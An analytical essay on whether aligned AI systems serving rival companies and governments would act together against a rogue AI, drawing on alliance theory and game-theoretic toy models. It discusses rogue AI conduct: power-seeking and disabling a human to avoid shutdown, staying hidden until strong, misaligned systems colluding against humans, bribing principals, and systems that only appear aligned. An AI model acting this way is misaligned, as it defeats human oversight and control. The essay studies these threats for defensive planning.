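# Would aligned AI systems serving rival firms and states act together against a rogue AI?

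## The question: many defenders, one rogue

Companies and governments increasingly hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that plan and act with little supervision. Researchers worried about this trend have long discussed whether an AI could go rogue, meaning that it pursues its own ends, is under nobody's control, and resists attempts to stop it. One hopeful view is that by the time a rogue AI appeared, many capable and well-behaved AI systems would already be at work and would stop it.

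The well-behaved systems, though, would belong to companies that compete for the same customers and states that spy on each other. Even if they all work as intended, it is unclear whether their owners would warn each other, share resources and act together.

### The argument from incumbents

Yann LeCun, the longtime head of AI research at Facebook (now Meta), made the best-known version of the hopeful argument. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece that dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The public argument that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected with a toy example. Suppose a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human nearby might switch it off, and the machine has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching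 the coffee then includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the machine a goal of gaining power.

LeCun replied with a list of safeguards, the last of which is a short version of the incumbent argument. He wrote that a second machine whose only job was to neutralise the dangerous one would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador imagined "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell found that idea terrifying, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, took Russell's point to be that an armed protector can also have the wrong goals. LeCun answered that the defenders would be like police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people.

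LeCun was still making the argument in January 2024, when he told TIME that the future would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, as police or armies do. When the interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful model, LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own guns.

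I think the interviewer had found the weak spot, even if the conversation moved on.

A police force has one chain of command and one budget, while LeCun's good systems would have several of each. In 2019 he set the condition that the good systems have computing resources similar to the rogue's. If a rogue controls more computing power than any single defender but less than all of them together, the defenders can meet that condition only by pooling theirs.

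The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, offers a more careful version. He lists defensive work that AI systems could do before and during an attack: securing software, watching for rogue activity, blocking attempts to manipulate people, and preparing countermeasures to specific threats such as engineered diseases. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to improve the world's defences radically but still unable to disempower humanity. He is unsure that this period will occur or that it will last. Much of the work needs no broad alliance, since many small improvements made separately can add up. Carlsmith also treats cooperation between rivals as something AI might help bring about, for instance by negotiating deals and making promises verifiable, rather than simply assuming it.

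Seth Herd, a researcher who writes on alignment, doubts the premise. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he pictures a growing number of powerful systems, each obedient to a different human, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where whoever attacks first probably wins. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, but all do worse if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. He thinks humanity could survive this for a while if a handful of governments controlled all such systems, and he has some hope that those few would act together. Beyond that, he wants coordination strategies that nobody has yet proposed.

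### Principals, intent alignment and rogues

A principal is the person, company or state an AI system acts for. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, whatever the principal wants towards everyone else.

Suppose laboratories A and B each run a perfectly intent-aligned system. A rogue AI gets into A's servers, and A's managers decide to keep quiet until after a product launch. A's system helps them do so, and B's system gets no warning before the rogue arrives. Neither system has malfunctioned, since an intent-aligned system does what its operators want. For the same reason, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* counts an intent-aligned superintelligence as a danger in its own right when it serves a bad actor, a rogue state or a company bent on taking over.

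Herd expects builders to make the first very capable systems follow orders rather than give them good values of their own, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build. One commenter on his post replied that a coalition could order its systems to "do the right thing", which may be true, though someone would first have to form the coalition.

As for rogues, Carlsmith defines rogue behaviour as seeking to gain and keep power in problematic and unintended ways. A system that does this needs the ability to plan, goals that reach far enough into the future for power to be useful, and an incentive. He breaks the incentive into parts, which a crude formula can combine. Going rogue pays, from the system's point of view, when

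$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $A$ the value of the power gained, $I$ the system's dislike of what it must do along the way, $F$ its dislike of failing, and $S$ its satisfaction with behaving normally. With invented values of 10 for $A - I$, 5 for $F$ and 1 for $S$, the system would prefer to attack only if its chance of success were above 40%. A credible joint defence lowers $p$, so it can deter an attack.

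Cooperation among defenders cannot deter or stop every rogue AI. Carlsmith discusses the extreme case of a system so far ahead that it can take over easily by many routes, so fear of failure no longer deters it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates incidents where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". Cooperation decides the outcome only when a single defender could not stop the rogue but several together could.

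### What the defenders would have to do

A joint response is action by two or more rival principals to detect, warn of, contain or remove a rogue AI. A defender acting alone can get much further with some of these tasks than with others.

A developer can start looking for a rogue AI in its own logs and data centres without asking anyone. But a rogue might rent servers from one company, pay with money stolen from a second and break into a third, so that each sees only a fragment that looks like ordinary crime. If the rogue began as a rival's model, the earliest signs are probably in the rival's records.

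A lone defender is weakest at attribution, which means working out who or what is behind an attack and whether anyone ordered it. To officials in Washington, a rogue AI's attack from servers in China looks much like a Chinese attack, and China holds most of the evidence that nobody in Beijing ordered it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. Even full access to the evidence would not settle attribution if each side suspected the other of faking it.

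Anyone can send a warning, but it helps only if a recipient believes it and acts on it. Sending one also has a downside for the sender, since a useful warning tends to reveal which defences failed.

Efforts to deny the rogue computing power and money are only as effective as the least cooperative provider. A cloud company can close accounts on its own machines, and a bank can freeze its own customers' funds, but the rogue can then move to a provider that has not acted. Some limits on its resources arise without any agreement. Carlsmith notes that ordinary AI systems competing in the economy leave less easy money and influence for a rogue to pick up, though he doubts that this is the best use of safety effort. Prevention likewise depends on the least careful laboratory. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues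 (2025) urge governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A laboratory can guard its own weights perfectly and still face a rogue that escaped from a careless competitor.

Patching, or repairing the flaws a rogue exploits, is the task best suited to a single defender, because one capable system can find a flaw, write the repair and publish it for everybody. Carlsmith suggests that if AI labour could prove enough of the world's code secure, overall cybersecurity might change radically. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes a related point about physical defences in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. On this argument, the defender need not have the strongest AI. But other people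 still have to install a software repair, and a state that uses the same flaw for espionage has a reason to keep it secret.

Removing the copies is harder. A defender can delete those on its own machines, but the rest are on other people's computers, often abroad. Accessing those computers without permission is a break-in, and a foreign government may see it as an attack. Another commenter on Herd's post expected that laboratories would not try to block other projects at all, because doing so is risky, probably illegal and generally none of their business.

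A single actor could in principle take drastic measures against a rogue AI at short notice, without help from others. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a nuclear explosion far above the ground that damages electronics over a wide area), a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue. The pulse or the shutdown would also damage the actor's rivals, who might not agree that the emergency was real.

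### The rivals at the end of 2026

The principals that matter most in late 2026 are the leading AI developers in the United States and China and the two countries' governments. The leading US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete for customers, researchers and computing power. China's developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Each government has armed forces, intelligence services and legal power over the companies in its territory. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

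The membership of this group will change. Several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. With that lag, a newcomer could come close to the incumbents' present abilities in about three months. Retraining can also remove much of the good behaviour that the original developer trained into the model. A newcomer would still lack the incumbents' computing power, so it could run fewer copies.

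A short lag also leaves little time to prepare. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. He is responding to the hope that an AI scientist will solve the safety problem in that gap, but his argument applies equally to the hope that incumbents will have time then to organise a common defence.

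All of this assumes that the incumbents are aligned. Nobody has established that about present systems, and the incidents of 2026, in which developers' own agents broke into outside organisations, count against assuming it in practice. If the defenders are untrustworthy, the hopeful argument has already failed, and their willingness to cooperate might make matters worse. Byrnes (2022) also argues, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, that alignment does not guarantee victory. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the question of whether the rivals would act together if their systems did what their principals want.

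There are four main views:

- A common danger unites rivals, because a rogue AI would threaten all of them more than they threaten each other.
- Rivalry and free-riding keep the defenders apart, since each fears that the others will gain more from cooperation or leave it to pay the bill.
- AI systems can cooperate where their principals cannot, by checking claims, negotiating quickly and making commitments that the other side can verify.
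- AI systems inherit their principals' mistrust, because a faithful agent of a suspicious government or company will keep its secrets and guard against its rivals.

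## The view that a common danger unites rivals

A rogue AI able to take power from both Washington and Beijing would threaten each government's survival, which each values more than any advantage over the other. People who expect a joint response reason that both governments would therefore help to stop it, even without trusting or liking each other, and would put off their quarrels over trade and Taiwan.

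Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, recalls an analogy for common danger from Arnold Wolfers, an earlier theorist of international politics. When a house is on fire, almost everyone inside runs for the exits, so an observer can predict what they will do without knowing their preferences. The analogy gives the view only half of the support it needs, because it shows people reacting to a danger in the same way but not working together to put out the fire.

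### Why states ally against threats

The most developed version of the view comes from the study of alliances. Balance-of-power theorists such as Kenneth Waltz held that states join the weaker side to hold back the strongest state. The American political scientist Stephen Walt pointed out that the Cold War fits this poorly. His *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) puts the United States' share of world output in 1950 at about 40% and the Soviet Union's at 13.5%, yet most of the world's power ended up on the American side. By the 1980s that side led the Soviet side by more than three to one in economic output and nearly two to one in population.

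In his balance-of-threat theory, Walt argued that states ally against whichever state looks most dangerous to them, which need not be the strongest. He named four sources of threat. Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as people, industry and wealth. Proximity matters because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one. Offensive capability is the means to attack others, and perceived intention is how aggressive the state seems to others.

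*Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) argues for joining the threatened side mostly because of what happens after a victory. A state that helps a dominant power win must then rely on that power's continued goodwill, so it is safer to ally with states that cannot easily dominate their partners. A newcomer also has more influence within the side that needs it more.

Walt tested the theory on the Middle East and Southwest Asia. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he concluded that states ally against a threat far more often than they side with it. He also found that ideology mattered less than security. This supports the hopeful view, because a communist party and an elected government would not need to settle their ideological differences before fighting the same rogue AI.

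A weak state may try to appease the greater threat before resisting it, as Iran did with the Soviet Union in 1946. Soviet troops were still in the country after the Second World War, and the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, began with concessions. He agreed to an oil deal and took three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet. By September he had concluded that conciliation was failing. He kept asking the Americans what help he could count on, and they mainly advised him to rely on the United Nations. In October, still without a firm promise of support, he removed the Tudeh from the cabinet on the Shah's orders, before the United States announced any sale of arms. The victims of a fast-growing rogue AI might not have months to try appeasement first.

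### How threatening a rogue AI would look

A rogue AI's aggregate power would be the computing power, money and running copies it controls. Just after escaping, it would have very little of these, so on this measure it would look much less dangerous to China than the United States does. But its power could grow far faster than a state's, since it could copy itself onto any suitable machine it captures.

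Proximity makes a broad coalition more likely. Walt meant geographic proximity, and an ocean gives some protection from an army, but a rogue AI on the internet is about equally close to every connected machine. Some principals would still feel further from the threat than others. The company whose servers hold its copies is directly exposed, while a government that keeps its military networks off the internet may think it has time.

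Even a rogue AI with few resources could have high offensive capability if it is good at breaking into computers or deceiving people. The hopeful view is strongest on perceived intention. Rival states have dealt with each other for decades and have some idea of what the other side wants and fears, whereas a rogue AI has no such record. It also has no cities or population that anyone could threaten in return.

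However, all of this depends on who officials believe sent the rogue AI. If U.S. officials think China sent it, every attack makes China look more aggressive, and balance-of-threat theory then predicts an alliance against China.

Even with correct attribution, each government still has to conclude for itself that the rogue is more dangerous than its rival, and governments may reach that conclusion at different times. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. A government that doubts this will probably also be slower to believe that an escaped language model could overthrow it.

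The theory yields no prediction while the rogue AI is hidden. Schweller stresses that Walt studied only states facing a serious outside threat, and that a state perceiving no such threat can neither balance against it nor side with it, as Walt defines those terms. Walt attributed the slow response to Nazi Germany to confusion about Hitler's aims and noted that the delay ended once events made those aims clear, which is reassuring only if a rogue AI's aims also become clear in time.

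Balancing is also less likely when the threatened state is weak, when it has no credible allies, or when the war is nearly decided. These conditions and the problem of the hidden rogue leave a limited period in which a coalition is likely under the theory. The rogue must have done enough to frighten several principals but still be weak enough for them to beat. A rogue that understood this would stay hidden for as long as it could.

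The theory is about states and applies to companies only by analogy. A rival's better product can put a company out of business but rarely destroys a state. An AI developer short of money may reasonably fear its competitor's next model more than a rogue AI that has so far damaged only the competitor, and it may also expect its government to deal with the rogue. Companies would therefore probably unite against a common danger later than states would, unless governments ordered them to help.

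### When the shared danger leads to sabotage

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority, it puts every state's security at risk, which is almost exactly the premise of the hopeful view.

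Hendrycks and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the common danger of a state losing control of its AI. They argue that if the state keeps control of a very powerful AI, its rivals' survival is in danger too, so rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. They could covertly sabotage its training runs or, at the extreme, physically attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to strike because the other would strike back. They think MAIM already roughly describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear signals about escalation, data centres far from cities, and openness about what happens inside those data centres.

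Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. He gives about 70% to the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60% to China then delaying American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The probability of all three is therefore about 25%. He doubts the argument partly because China might fear escalation, expect to catch up anyway, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it even from a superintelligence.

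He also points out that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both countries, which for China would be no better than American dominance. Before any AI has escaped, then, the common danger from China's perspective is an American laboratory. Under balance-of-threat theory, China has a reason to act against that laboratory but no particular reason to help the Americans run it safely.

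If a rogue AI escaped and was running in an American data centre that its owners could no longer shut down, Chinese plans for disabling that data centre might become useful to Washington. American officials would still have to believe that China meant the attack as help.

Preparing for sabotage also weakens the defenses against a rogue AI. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the Americans might then stop trusting their own models for sensitive work. Those models would be needed to fight a rogue. Another policy he lists for making MAIM work is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. A rogue AI could exploit the same security gaps.

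Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nations' interests do coincide in one area, because all of them want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material. Records of the chips' locations would also help to find the machines a rogue AI was using. Delaney adds that a stable standoff would give both countries a reason to develop ways of checking each other's AI projects, and those could outlast the standoff.

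### Which AI systems would stand together

The coalition might also form among the AI systems themselves. In 2023 Hendrycks described an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that restrains defectors. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace among its subjects. Unlike Walt's alliances, which form in response to a threat, a Leviathan would already be operating when the rogue appeared, so it could act before governments noticed the danger.

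A group of AI systems strong enough to contain any other AI system could probably also overrule the firms or states that some of its members serve. If most of the group's computing power were in the United States, Chinese officials would see it as powerful, close at hand, and with intentions they could not check. By Walt's measures of threat, they might therefore fear it more than the rogue AI.

Writers on AI alignment forums argue that AI systems have reason to fear each other, because a new system with different goals could destroy what an existing system values as easily as what humans value. In their view, that danger ends only when a coalition can prevent anyone, anywhere, from building such a system. Systems with some loyalty to humans are natural members of this coalition because they already agree about part of what they want to protect.

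The same writers think aligned systems could fall behind a rogue AI. An AI with a simple goal may find it easy to build a smarter successor with the same goal, while one that cares about human welfare in all its complexity has to go slowly or risk building a successor that cares about something else. One reply is that systems which accept limits for the good of a community are easier to cooperate with, so they might make up for their slower progress by having more allies. Nobody has measured either effect.

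Other writers expect misaligned AI systems to ally with each other against humans. They are responding to a proposal to control untrustworthy AI systems by setting them against each other. According to the proposal, systems misaligned in different ways have no loyalty to one another, so each could profit from reporting the others' plots to humans. The critics answer that the systems would gain more by taking humanity's resources and dividing them among themselves.

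In the more exotic versions of this answer, very capable systems reason so similarly that each can predict the others' choices without communicating, or they jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. The simpler version requires only that the systems bargain often. Two colonial powers that hate each other can still agree to divide a territory, because their diplomats meet constantly and rarely include the inhabitants. A local leader who tries to play them off against each other finds that they have already discussed his offer and made each other a better one. Humans would be in his position, since AI systems can exchange thousands of proposals in the time a person needs to read one.

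The colonial comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In eighteenth-century North America, Britain and France fought each other repeatedly, and both recruited Native American allies for those wars. Fast bargaining makes a deal easier to find, but it does not make it attractive to a party that is already doing well. An incumbent AI with legal access to large data centres and the trust of its principal would risk both for a share of a conquest that might fail.

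The argument also assumes that the systems are misaligned. An intent-aligned system has no use for a share of its principal's property, and among aligned systems quick communication would help defenders as much as it helps plotters. A mixed group is still a worry. If one of five incumbents only appears to be aligned, the other four would be sharing their plans with a system that might prefer the rogue to win.

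### Separate deals with the rogue

Even a perfectly aligned AI system will help the rogue AI if the firm or state it serves decides to. In alliance theory, joining the side that poses the threat is called bandwagoning. Walt wrote that a state may do this because it hopes to divert the attack to someone else, or because it wants a share of the spoils, as Mussolini did when he declared war on a collapsing France in 1940.

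Schweller thinks Walt made bandwagoning look rarer than it is. Walt studied only states under threat, which left out states that join the winning side because they hope to gain from it. Schweller argues that states balance to protect what they have and bandwagon to get what they want, so dissatisfied states are the most likely to bandwagon. Among the firms and states that AI systems serve, this suggests the likeliest bandwagoners are a company about to lose the race or a government that expects to be permanently second.

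Schweller describes Steven David's argument that insecure leaders in poor countries often side with a hostile foreign power to survive a more dangerous threat, which may be domestic. For the same reason, a president who expects a coup next week may well accept a rogue AI's help in reading the generals' messages.

Holders of the hopeful view can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a rogue AI which had defeated everybody else would be under no pressure to keep its promises. Walt's warning about relying on a dominant power's goodwill therefore applies especially strongly to it. But a recipient doesn't need to trust a rogue that delivers its side of the bargain first, for example by handing over a competitor's trade secrets or an enemy's war plans. The rogue may also want little in return, perhaps a two-week delay in a government's search of its data centres.

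A crude calculation shows who would be cheapest to buy. Let $V$ be the value a principal places on its own survival, $p$ the defenders' chance of winning with its help and $p'$ their chance without it. The rogue pays $g$ in advance and promises to spare the principal if it wins, and the principal gives that promise a probability $q$ of being kept. If the defenders would not punish the deal, accepting it pays when

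$$g > (p - p')V - (1 - p')qV$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $V$ is 100, $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.1. A minor member whose departure lowers the defenders' chance to 0.7 would accept any offer worth more than 7. A major member whose departure lowers it to 0.2 would want more than 52. The rogue would therefore need to offer least to members who think the others will manage without them. One such deal would gain it little, but several could add up.

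These deals would be less attractive if the defenders punished them after winning. With a penalty of 20 for anyone caught, the smallest offer the minor member would accept rises from 7 to 21, but the major member's rises only from 52 to 56. The penalty applies only if the defenders win, which is less likely when the major member has taken a deal. The defenders would also have to find out about the deal, and a government that kept its side by searching its data centres slowly could say it was being careful.

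The Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 raises the same difficulty. Schweller asks whether Stalin was siding with Hitler to divert a German attack elsewhere or leaving Britain and France to do the fighting, and suspects that there is no real difference between the two. Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months after the pact was signed.

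## The view that rivalry and free-riding leave the defenders divided

A government can turn down every offer from a rogue AI and still do nothing to stop it. It may fear that a joint effort would leave its rival stronger, or it may expect the rival to stop the rogue AI anyway. It can hold back for either reason even if it fully understands how dangerous the rogue AI is. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied both reasons for decades, mostly in military alliances and trade.

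### When the rival gains more

Suppose a rogue AI is copying itself through American and Chinese networks, and the two governments could hunt it together by showing each other how they detect intruders. Both would be safer from the rogue. But if the American methods are better, China would learn more from the exchange, and its spies could later use that knowledge to hide in American networks. American officials might therefore prefer a slower hunt that keeps their methods secret.

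People who hold this view worry about relative gains, meaning what one party gains from cooperation compared with what its rival gains. Waltz made the general argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that two states will not cooperate, even when both would gain a lot, while each fears how the other will use its added strength. No higher authority protects a state that falls behind, so each has to watch how its strength compares with its rivals'.

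Joseph Grieco developed the point in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a critique of scholars who thought international institutions could help states to cooperate. Institutions can help to catch cheats, but Grieco argued that a state may refuse a deal that everyone would keep, simply because its partner would gain more. He expressed this in a formula. If $V$ is a state's own payoff, $W$ its partner's and $s$ its sensitivity to the gap between them, the state values the deal at

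$$U = V - s(W - V)$$

Grieco held that $s$ is above zero even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's verbal argument does. In his example, a deal gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under the verbal argument, the first state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. Under the formula, with $s$ at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the first state, which accepts because the value is above zero.

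Lieshout's other objection matters more for a rogue AI. He argued that Grieco compared the two partners' gains but neglected what would happen to each without a deal. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more, Lieshout wrote, and still join the alliance if a common enemy would otherwise certainly destroy it. In the hunt for the rogue, American officials would have to weigh the loss of their secrets against what the rogue would do if it escaped. If they think they can catch it without China's help, China's larger gain becomes a good reason to refuse the deal.

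Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that the worry about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but argued that it matters much less among several. Suppose, for example, that developers A and B exchange threat intelligence, and A gains 3 while B gains 4. If they are the only two developers, A falls behind by 1. If there are three others who gain nothing, A's four rivals gain 1 on average, so A ends up 2 ahead of the average rival. If A refused the exchange, B could also make a similar deal with another developer, and A would fall behind them both.

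This reasoning favours private exchanges among a few companies. It applies less well to containing the rogue, because everyone benefits from containment, including the three developers who contributed nothing. It also gives Washington and Beijing little reason to cooperate, since each may regard the other as the only rival that matters.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. A rival's extra gain is dangerous mainly if the rival can use it against you. As an essay from E-International Relations summarises it, the prospects for cooperation are therefore bleak when states would lose little by fighting, but cooperation becomes feasible when they would lose enough. Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International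 Cooperation* (1993). He said that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

How much the United States and China would lose by fighting each other depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives advances in AI. The political scientist James Fearon expects it to. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with a massive economic and military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, each government can tolerate the other gaining somewhat more than it does from a joint response.

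For the sake of argument, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adopts the opposite assumption, that the first state to build superintelligence could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. It does so because people who want the United States to race for superintelligence rely on that assumption. Officials who believe it would be reluctant to share anything that might speed up a rival's AI research. They could still share a list of the servers the rogue uses, which reveals little, while withholding the AI system that found them.

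People may also misjudge who gains more. Roberts and Davidai (2021), in *The Psychology of Asymmetric Zero-Sum Beliefs*, found that people in several settings, including international relations, more readily believe that others gain at their expense than the reverse. Two governments considering the same proposal could therefore each conclude that the other gains more, and both could refuse it.

### Leaving others to pay

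A defender that doesn't care whether its rival gains may still contribute too little, because it can free-ride, enjoying a shared defence while leaving others to provide it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser gave the standard account in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which treats an alliance's protection as a public good, meaning that it benefits every member whether or not that member contributes. Once the United States deters an attack on the whole of NATO, extra Belgian spending adds little to Belgium's safety. Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO members with larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

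A rogue AI would create a similar imbalance. A company that runs a large part of the world's data centres has much to lose and could make a visible difference. A small developer could do little, and would be protected anyway if the large company succeeded. Unlike a state worried about relative gains, the small developer would welcome its rival spending heavily on the common defence.

The defenders could reserve some benefits for those who contribute. In Kreps and Brundage's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards separating military from civilian AI. Companies would have a reason to join because outsiders could lose access to lucrative markets. A defence group could similarly share its warnings only with members that send their own. But it could not stop non-contributors from benefiting if the rogue were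 defeated, and withholding a warning might leave an unprotected network for the rogue to use.

How badly free-riding damages a defence also depends on how individual efforts combine, as Jack Hirshleifer argued in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along his own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least effort determines how safe everyone is. He called this a weakest-link good. For a best-shot good, only the greatest effort counts. His example was a set of anti-missile batteries facing a single incoming missile, where one hit saves everybody.

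Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. An islander who builds a low dike floods his own land along with his neighbours', and their higher dikes cannot save him. But the owner of a missile battery can hope that someone else has bought a better one.

Guarding model weights and cutting off a rogue AI's computing power and money are weakest-link tasks, since one careless laboratory or provider can undo everyone else's work. Removing the rogue's copies is also a weakest-link task, at least if one surviving copy can replace the others. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

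Finding a software flaw and writing the repair is a best-shot task, since a second team working on the same flaw adds little. Developing a tool that recognises the rogue's activity is also a best-shot task. Installing the repair is closer to a weakest-link task, because the rogue can enter a network through a single unrepaired machine. Searching for the rogue falls between the two, since each company that checks its own records adds to the search.

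Hirshleifer's result is encouraging about weakest-link tasks only if the careless party also suffers when the defence fails and can afford to do better. A cloud provider short of money may keep a suspicious-looking customer who pays on time. Its competitors could pay for its security, but if the provider is Chinese and the competitors are American, they would be strengthening a rival's industry, which raises the question of relative gains again.

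Free-riding does little harm in a best-shot task when one defender benefits enough to do the whole job. For example, a developer with thousands of machines exposed to the same flaw would probably repair it even if nobody else paid. Free-riding is more dangerous when several defenders are equally able to do the job and each expects another to start.

### Waiting for someone else to fight

When states facing an enemy leave the fighting to each other, scholars call it buck-passing. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that in a world with several great powers, buck-passing depends largely on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. Leaders who expect attackers to win quickly cannot risk losing an ally, so they rush to its side even if it behaved recklessly. If they expect defenders to hold out, they can wait while others wear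 the enemy down, as Christensen and Snyder thought leaders did in the 1930s.

By this logic, a rogue AI that breaks into one network after another within hours should bring the defenders together, while a slower one would tempt them to wait. A company that trusts its own security could watch the rogue attack a competitor, use what it learns to improve its own defences, and perhaps win some of the competitor's customers. Waiting would be a serious mistake, though, if the rogue used the time to collect computing power.

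Defenders could also make the opposite error. If several companies instructed their AI systems to immediately assist any company in the group that came under attack, so that none could wait, a false alarm or a fight that one company started would draw in all the others.

Some governments respond weakly to a threat even when they have no one else to leave it to. Schweller called this underbalancing in *Unanswered Threats* (2004) and looked for its causes in domestic politics. He asked whether a country's leaders agree about the threat, whether they are united among themselves, whether society is united, and whether the government is at risk of losing power.

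All four could matter in a rogue AI crisis. A president's advisers might disagree over whether an escaped system is a software fault or an attack. Or they might agree but hesitate to close large data centres, because banks and hospitals use them and an election is six weeks away. An observer in Beijing could easily mistake that hesitation for a decision to leave the problem to China. The remedies differ, since a promise of Chinese help might persuade a government that is leaving the problem to others but would not settle a quarrel inside the White House.

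### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers shows how free-riding and relative gains interact. Two defenders must each decide whether to help against a rogue AI. They contain it with probability 0.9 if both help, 0.6 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. A defender loses $c$ by helping, and each defender loses $L = 20$ if the rogue wins. A defender's expected loss, including $c$ if it helps, is then as follows.

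| | The rival helps | The rival does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **The defender helps** | $c + 2$ | $c + 8$ |
| **The defender does not help** | 8 | 16 |

If the rival helps, joining in lowers the defender's expected loss from the rogue by 6, from 8 to 2. If the rival does nothing, acting alone lowers it by 8, from 16 to 8. So when $c$ is below 6, helping is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. At a cost of 3, both defenders help and each has an expected loss of 5, including that cost.

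When $c$ is between 6 and 8, a defender wants to help only if its rival does not. This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When $c$ is 7 and its rival helps, a defender expects to lose 9 if it helps too and 8 if it does not. If its rival does not help, the defender expects to lose 15 if it helps and 16 if it does not.

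Either defender could end up doing the work, and nothing in the game determines which one. If they have to choose at the same time without talking, one stable outcome has each of them helping half the time. Neither then helps in a quarter of cases, and the overall chance of containing the rogue is 57.5%. That is slightly worse than if they had agreed that one of them would act, and far below the 90% chance if both helped.

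When helping costs each defender between 8 and 14, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 10, each defender does better by not helping, whatever its rival does, so neither helps and each expects to lose 16. If both helped, each would expect to lose only 12. Above 14, even a joint response costs each defender more than it is worth.

Rivalry enters when each defender values its own payoff minus $k$ times its rival's. With $k$ at zero, it ignores how the rival fares. With $k$ at 1, it would gladly give up one unit to deprive the rival of slightly more than one. Suppose the rival is already helping. The defender's own help saves it $0.3L$, but also saves the rival $0.3L$, which the defender counts as a disadvantage of $0.3Lk$. The rival pays its own cost either way, so that cost drops out. The defender helps if

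$$c \leq 0.3L(1-k)$$

If the rival is not helping, the same reasoning gives the condition for acting alone:

$$c \leq 0.4L(1-k)$$

In the case with low $c$, where $c$ is 3 and $L$ is 20, both defenders would help if they ignored each other's payoffs. The first condition fails once $k$ rises above 0.5, and the second once it rises above 0.625. Between those values, rivalry turns the game into Chicken. Above 0.625 neither defender helps, and each expects to lose 16, compared with 5 if both had helped.

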